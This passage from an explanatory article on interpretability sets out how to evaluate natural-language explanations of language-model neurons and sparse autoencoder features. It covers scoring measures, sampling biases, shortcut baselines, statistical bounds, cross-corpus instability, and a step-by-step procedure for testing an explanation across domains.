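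The missing labels test removes the labels from a random half of the inputs marked as fitting the explanation, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks more inputs at random until twice as many are marked, which imitates one that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests. The fall only has to exceed 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

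They tried 18 measures on units from image and language models, and on simulated neurons with perfect explanations. Only five clearly passed: F1, Pearson correlation (which OpenAI used), cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the share of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, out of all inputs that do at least one.

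The table shows some of these measures for a neuron that activates on one input in 10,000. The figures follow from the measures' definitions.

| Measure | Correct explanation | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

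An explanation that is too broad can still have high recall, and one that is too narrow can still have high precision. Accuracy barely drops in either case, because the neuron is inactive on nearly every input and both explanations correctly predict that.

Most of the failures occur because the neuron rarely activates. If it activated on a tenth of inputs, doubling the positive labels would cut accuracy to 0.9, a noticeable drop. A measure can therefore work in one domain and fail in another. For example, accuracy might reveal that an explanation of a date neuron is too broad in a chronicle, where dates are common, but not in a novel.

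Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used real broader categories instead of random extra labels. They still treat the tests as a minimum, and a measure that passes can have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, depends on a neuron's average activation, so adding the same constant to every activation changes the score.

Even a good single score may not show why an explanation fails in a new domain. For the invented neuron that responds to dates and opening brackets, the explanation "dates" has an F1 of 0.87 in the encyclopaedia and 0.02 in code. Reporting precision and recall separately shows that only recall fell. Precision is the same in both, so the neuron still responds to dates in code.

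Oikarinen and colleagues think the BERT illusion arose partly because the researchers looked only at top-activating sentences, which amounts to measuring only recall. They knew of no study with human raters that had used a measure that passes both tests.

### What do top and random excerpts miss?

OpenAI scored its explanations on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a random sample, but it fails the extra labels test on a mix like OpenAI's. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 at random. On this mixed sample, doubling the labels lowered the score for only 60 percent of real units, compared with 99.9 percent when they used all the data.

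A few random inputs rarely include one that shows the explanation is wrong, as with the invented "2000" neuron. The inputs that activate the neuron most strongly don't help much either, because an explanation that is too broad still fits them.

They also tested the measures on units whose correct explanation is known. Each unit in GPT-2 XL's output layer gives the probability of one particular next token, so that token is the explanation. They took the units for 500 common tokens, paired each unit with every candidate token, scored the pairs, and checked how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one close to 0. Correlation scored 0.999 over all 204,800 tokens of text and 0.77 on top and random inputs. For GPT-2 Small, the figures were 0.99 and 0.67.

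These units are easy to explain, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may differ from them. The wrong explanations were also easy to reject because they named other tokens, rather than being slightly too broad. Recall scored 0.995 in this experiment even though it completely failed the extra labels test. So the experiment shows that top-and-random sampling makes a good measure worse, but a high score in it doesn't show that a measure can detect subtle mistakes.

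Researchers can correct for the sampling by weighting each token. In a corpus of 204,800 tokens, the top 0.2 percent contains about 410, so each of 25 sampled from there would stand for about 16. Each of the 25 random tokens would stand for about 8,200. Weighting removes the bias on average, but it can't make up for having too few random tokens, because a single unusual one could swing the whole score.

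Estimating precision and recall from separate samples is usually more practical. Precision needs only inputs that fit the explanation, and recall needs only inputs that activate the neuron, so nobody has to label thousands of inputs that do neither. Huang and colleagues did something similar for GPT-2, using generated sentences to estimate precision and corpus text to estimate recall. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining methods this way because generated text alone can't show that an explanation is too narrow.

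### Can a score be high without the explanation?

A scorer can sometimes do well because of how the researchers built the test. Chen looked for such shortcuts in an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the explanations scored 0.160. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

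The rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. It predicts that the neuron is active on every token in those five excerpts and inactive everywhere else. If a neuron actually has the same positive activation on a tenth of the tokens in those excerpts and is inactive on all others, the rule is wrong about nine-tenths of the tokens it marks as active, yet its correlation with the real activations is 0.23.

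GPT-4 never received the order of the excerpts, so it didn't use this shortcut. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, which biases the comparison slightly against GPT-4. But the result shows that a score of 0.16 is less impressive than it sounds, because a scorer could reach it by recognising the right excerpts without knowing which words activate the neuron.

Chen separates these two abilities with a standard formula:

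$$r = \sqrt{BP}\;u + \sqrt{(1-B)(1-P)}\;v$$

Here *r* is the overall correlation between real and predicted activations, *u* is the correlation between their excerpt averages, and *v* is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' values. *B* is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and *P* is the same share for the predictions.

If a scorer makes the same prediction for every token in an excerpt, *P* is 1, the second term disappears, and the score can't exceed √*B*. For the 400 neurons, √*B* averaged 0.288, so a scorer given only each excerpt's average activation would have scored well above GPT-4.

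The formula also helps explain why Jev, a commercial model, scored higher than GPT-4 on these neurons. Jev was mainly better at telling which excerpts activate a neuron, which accounted for 0.027 of its 0.037 lead. The other 0.010 came from differences between tokens in the same excerpt.

Chen recommends two controls. The first is to shuffle the explanations so that the scorer gets one written for a different neuron. If the score stays high, the scorer isn't relying on the explanation. The second is to find the best rule that ignores the explanation and run it on the same examples, which shows how high a score the test's design allows without the explanation. A score counts as evidence for the explanation only if it is higher than the rule's score and shuffling lowers it to the rule's score or below.

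Both controls are necessary. Shuffling the explanations reduced Jev's score on the GPT-2 XL neurons to almost zero, so Jev clearly used them. But even with the unshuffled explanations, Jev scored lower than the rule that used only the order.

The problem can be worse in other tests. Neuronpedia stores results from a test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined 500 features, or directions, that a sparse autoencoder had learned from GPT-2 Small. In 91 percent of the activating passages, the most strongly activating token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked averaged 98 percent accuracy across fitting and non-fitting examples, while the language models averaged 84 percent. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed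 them from what seemed to be the right version of the code.

Chen removed the position clue by cutting the longer OpenWebText passages at random positions. On these, the best fixed position scored 0.015 and a rule given each passage's average activation scored 0.166. Jev scored 0.331, so most of its score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage. The result doesn't depend on Jev alone, since the open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 on the same passages with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

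Shuffling also helps test precision in a new domain. A French-language neuron may activate on nearly every French token, so "French names" could have a precision of 95 percent in French text, and so could "words about fishing" or any other explanation. Comparing the 95 percent with the neuron's overall activation rate in the domain, or with its precision for another neuron's explanation, would show that the score is little evidence for "French names".

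### How many examples are enough?

Statistical theory gives a rough answer, but only for the kind of text in the sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt a standard result about how well a trained model will do on new data. Suppose a researcher scores *m* candidate explanations on *n* independently drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every measured accuracy is within *ε* of its true value, where

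$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The result comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one explanation, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*nε*²). With *m* explanations, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most 2*m* exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this bound equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the formula.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, *ε* is √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or 0.023. The candidate with the highest measured accuracy could be less accurate than the true best one by at most 2*ε*, or 0.046. If the researcher tests only one explanation, written from other text, *m* is 1 and the error in its measured accuracy is at most 0.014.

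Such a tight bound is less useful than it seems, because accuracy fails both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. If a neuron activates on one input in 1,000, an explanation that predicts it never activates has an accuracy of 0.999, so a researcher could be very sure of the accuracy and still know nothing about the neuron.

The bound is much looser for precision and recall because each depends on only some of the examples. If 100 of the 10,000 examples fit the explanation, only those 100 are used to measure its precision, and with 1,000 candidates the error could be as large as 0.23. For one explanation chosen in advance, the error could be 0.14, and getting it down to 0.05 would take about 740 fitting examples. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so an ordinary confidence interval will usually be narrower. If 64 of 100 fitting examples activate the neuron, the 95 percent interval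 for precision is about 54 to 73 percent.

The examples also have to be independent. Ten thousand tokens from 20 contracts provide much less information than 10,000 tokens that each come from a different contract, because each contract repeats its own names and phrases. Sampling only a few passages from each of many documents is safer.

None of this protects someone who applies the explanation to a different domain. Let *s_A* be the explanation's true accuracy on encyclopaedia articles, *s_B* its true accuracy on contracts, and *ŝ_A* the accuracy measured on a sample of articles. The most that we can conclude is

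$$|\hat s_A - s_B| \le \varepsilon + |s_A - s_B|$$

Testing on more articles makes *ε* smaller but doesn't change the difference between *s_A* and *s_B*. With a million articles, a researcher would know almost exactly how well the explanation works on articles but would learn nothing new about contracts. The same is true of precision, recall and every other measure.

Yan and colleagues also propose using the bootstrap to check whether an explanation is stable. They create many new datasets by drawing examples from the original one with replacement, choose the best explanation for each dataset, and count how often each explanation is chosen. They tried this on neurons in image models, but not language models, with 100 resampled datasets for each neuron. In ResNet-50, the most common explanation was chosen 67 percent of the time with one labelling method and 79 percent with another. In ConvNeXt,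 the figures were only 54 and 28 percent.

Resampling the dataset could show whether the label for a neuron like BERT's number 221 depends on a few unusual sentences. Each sentence is missing from about 37 percent of the resampled datasets, so on average nearly four of the original top ten would drop out each time. If the label "song meanings" disappeared whenever certain questions were missing, it would depend too heavily on those questions.

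But resampling Quora only reuses Quora text, so "song meanings" could win in all 100 datasets and still fail on fiction. Yan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a short list of the most frequent winners will probably contain the right explanation. Their proof appears to treat the resampled datasets as independent samples from the wider world, although they all come from one corpus. It also assumes that the right explanation is among the candidates and clearly beats the others, but for neuron 221 the right explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

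### How much does changing the corpus move a score?

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They compared scores on text from the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code, and C4, a collection of web pages. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the corpus.

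The scores of individual features were much less consistent than the averages. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the variance between features reflects lasting differences among them, and the variance within features reflects how much each one's score changes from one condition to the next. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values near 0 mean that the scores reveal almost nothing lasting about individual features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

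| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The examples drawn from one corpus | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| The model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

These figures are for simulation scores. Much of the instability must be noise from the choice of examples rather than a difference between domains, so the top row doesn't show that most features mean something different in each corpus. Drawing new examples from the same corpus was at least as disruptive as switching corpora. The Pile and C4 are also fairly similar, yet the ten highest-scoring features on one overlapped less with the ten highest on the other than chance would predict.

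In detection, a test in which a model judges whether whole passages activate a feature, the choice of corpus accounted for half of the variation in scores on Apertus. Some of this variation could be real, since a feature that responds to Python code should get different scores on GitHub and Wikipedia. The researchers couldn't tell how much came from such features and how much from noise.

They also found that explanations with very similar wording can get very different scores. Similar wording therefore doesn't show that explanations of the same neuron written from news and from fiction work equally well.

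The study didn't test single neurons, but the choice of examples should add noise to their scores too, because a language model also explains them from a small number of examples and another predicts their activations from the explanation. The amount of noise may differ because many neurons activate more often than sparse autoencoder features, which usually activate rarely and so leave few examples to choose from. Neurons also seem more likely to respond to unrelated things, so real differences between domains could be larger for them.

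The 49 GPT-2 Small features that Chen tested were more stable, ranking similarly on both sets of passages when the explanations and scorer stayed the same. The instability in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* may therefore not apply to every pipeline. But because of that instability, a researcher who sees a score fall from 0.6 on news to 0.4 on fiction should first measure how much the score changes between two samples of news.

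### Do the proposed remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to write explanations from a mixed corpus, but combining the text before ranking it can remove most of the variety from the top examples. In most of the BERT study's comparisons, the ten highest-ranked examples from the combined text would all have come from one corpus. Ranking each domain separately and showing the explainer some examples from each would avoid this.

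A mixed test set can also hide failures. If contracts make up 1 percent of the examples, an explanation that is 98 percent accurate elsewhere and always wrong on contracts will have an overall accuracy of about 97 percent. That drop of about 1 percentage point is smaller than the 0.023 error the bound allows for 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidates. The mixed set is still useful if the researcher labels each example with its domain and reports results for each domain separately.

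Another remedy is to write several explanations for each neuron, one for each group of conditions, as Liu and colleagues do in NeuronScope. A language-model agent repeatedly revises each explanation and tests how well it predicts activations. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.1 in every layer they tested. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Most of the improvement came within five rounds.

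Using several explanations for one neuron should help with recall. "Dates or opening brackets" would cover everything that activates the invented neuron, in code and in the encyclopaedia. But each extra explanation can also match inputs that don't activate the neuron, and five loose explanations joined by "or" could match almost any text. Precision therefore needs to be measured for the whole list and for each explanation.

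NeuronScope also can't describe triggers that are missing from its source text, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to the diversity of the samples. Their main results compare the full system with a version that doesn't revise its explanations, but don't include a comparison with performance on a separate domain. Once an agent has used a passage's score to revise an explanation, that passage is no longer held-out text, so the final test needs passages that the agent hasn't used.

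A more radical remedy is to do without a corpus. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adapted a method for generating pictures of what activates neurons in image models. They started with a random input and changed it slightly 5,000 times, calculating each change to raise a chosen neuron's activation. The result didn't have to be a real word and could be any blend of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary.

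Across 924 coordinates in BERT's 12 layers, the synthetic inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the single real word that activated each neuron most. On average, the best real word reached only about 3 percent of the activation the neuron could produce.

The synthetic inputs are almost impossible to read. On average, the closest real word had a cosine similarity of only 0.124 to the synthetic input. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For one neuron, the three closest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". The closest real word was the one that most activated the neuron in only 0.3 percent of cases.

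Baeumel and colleagues doubt explanations based on real words because of the large gap in activation between real words and synthetic inputs. That seems too pessimistic if the explanation is only meant to describe how the neuron responds to text. No corpus will contain the synthetic inputs, so strong responses to them don't make an explanation wrong about contracts or novels. The experiments also used one word at a time, so they can't show whether a neuron responds to questions, quotations or other properties of whole sentences.

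The method did better with groups of neurons than with single ones. Inputs designed to activate 250 to 450 neurons at once seemed close in meaning to real words. This agrees with other evidence that BERT spreads information across many coordinates, but it doesn't help much with explaining a single coordinate.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

The following steps test one explanation on several domains. They assume that someone has already written the explanation from a particular corpus.

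1. Write down exactly what the explanation covers, and list the domains where you plan to use it. Choose an activation cut-off on the original corpus and keep it for every other domain. Many of OpenAI's explanations were too vague to test fairly, and a cut-off that moves with the corpus can't reveal that a neuron has gone quiet.

2. Check that your software reproduces some published activations. Chen recalculated the activations of sparse autoencoder features on stored passages and at first got a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the published values. Adding the special token that marks the start of a text raised it to 0.98. Without this check, a missing token could look like a change of domain.

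3. Draw new passages from many documents in each domain, including the original one. Exclude anything the explainer saw. Chen found that delphi, a widely available tool for scoring explanations, reused 10 of its 50 test examples for each feature from the examples it had shown to the explainer.

4. To measure precision, find passages that fit the explanation without looking at the neuron's activations, then count how many activate it. Use at least 200 if the domain has that many. If it has only a handful, report that the domain can't test the explanation.

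5. To measure recall, take a random sample of all the passages that activate the neuron above the cut-off, not just the strongest. Mix in some inactive passages and ask someone who doesn't know which are which to judge whether each fits. Calculate recall from the active ones. The BERT study's annotators sometimes saw patterns even in random sentences, so it is best not to tell readers what they should find.

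6. Repeat the test with explanations of other neurons, and record how often random passages from each domain activate the neuron. If possible, also write and test an explanation for a random direction in the same layer, since random directions looked as meaningful as neurons in BERT. If a language model predicts the activations, compare it with the best rule that ignores the explanation.

7. Draw a second sample from each domain and measure everything again. The corpus study showed that new examples alone can change a score a great deal, so a difference between domains is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the difference between two samples of the same domain.

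8. Report precision and recall for each domain with the number of examples, and don't average them.

The results for the explanation "dates" might look like this. The numbers are invented. Each percentage in the middle columns comes from 200 passages, and the brackets contain 95 percent intervals.

| Domain | Precision | Recall | Random passages that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia, new sample | 84% (78–88%) | 75% (69–80%) | 6% |
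| Fiction | 80% (74–85%) | 30% (24–37%) | 2% |
| Code | 22% (17–28%) | 3% (1–6%) | 20% |

In fiction, the neuron still responds to dates, but most of the passages that activate it contain no dates, so the explanation is correct but incomplete. In code, a passage with a date is hardly more likely to activate the neuron than a random passage, so the explanation is useless there. Perhaps the neuron responds to "March 4" but not to "2024-03-04", which the researcher could check by rewriting the dates in the same passages.

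The researcher could also write another explanation based on the fiction passages that activated the neuron but didn't mention a date. They would then need to test that explanation on passages that haven't been used yet.
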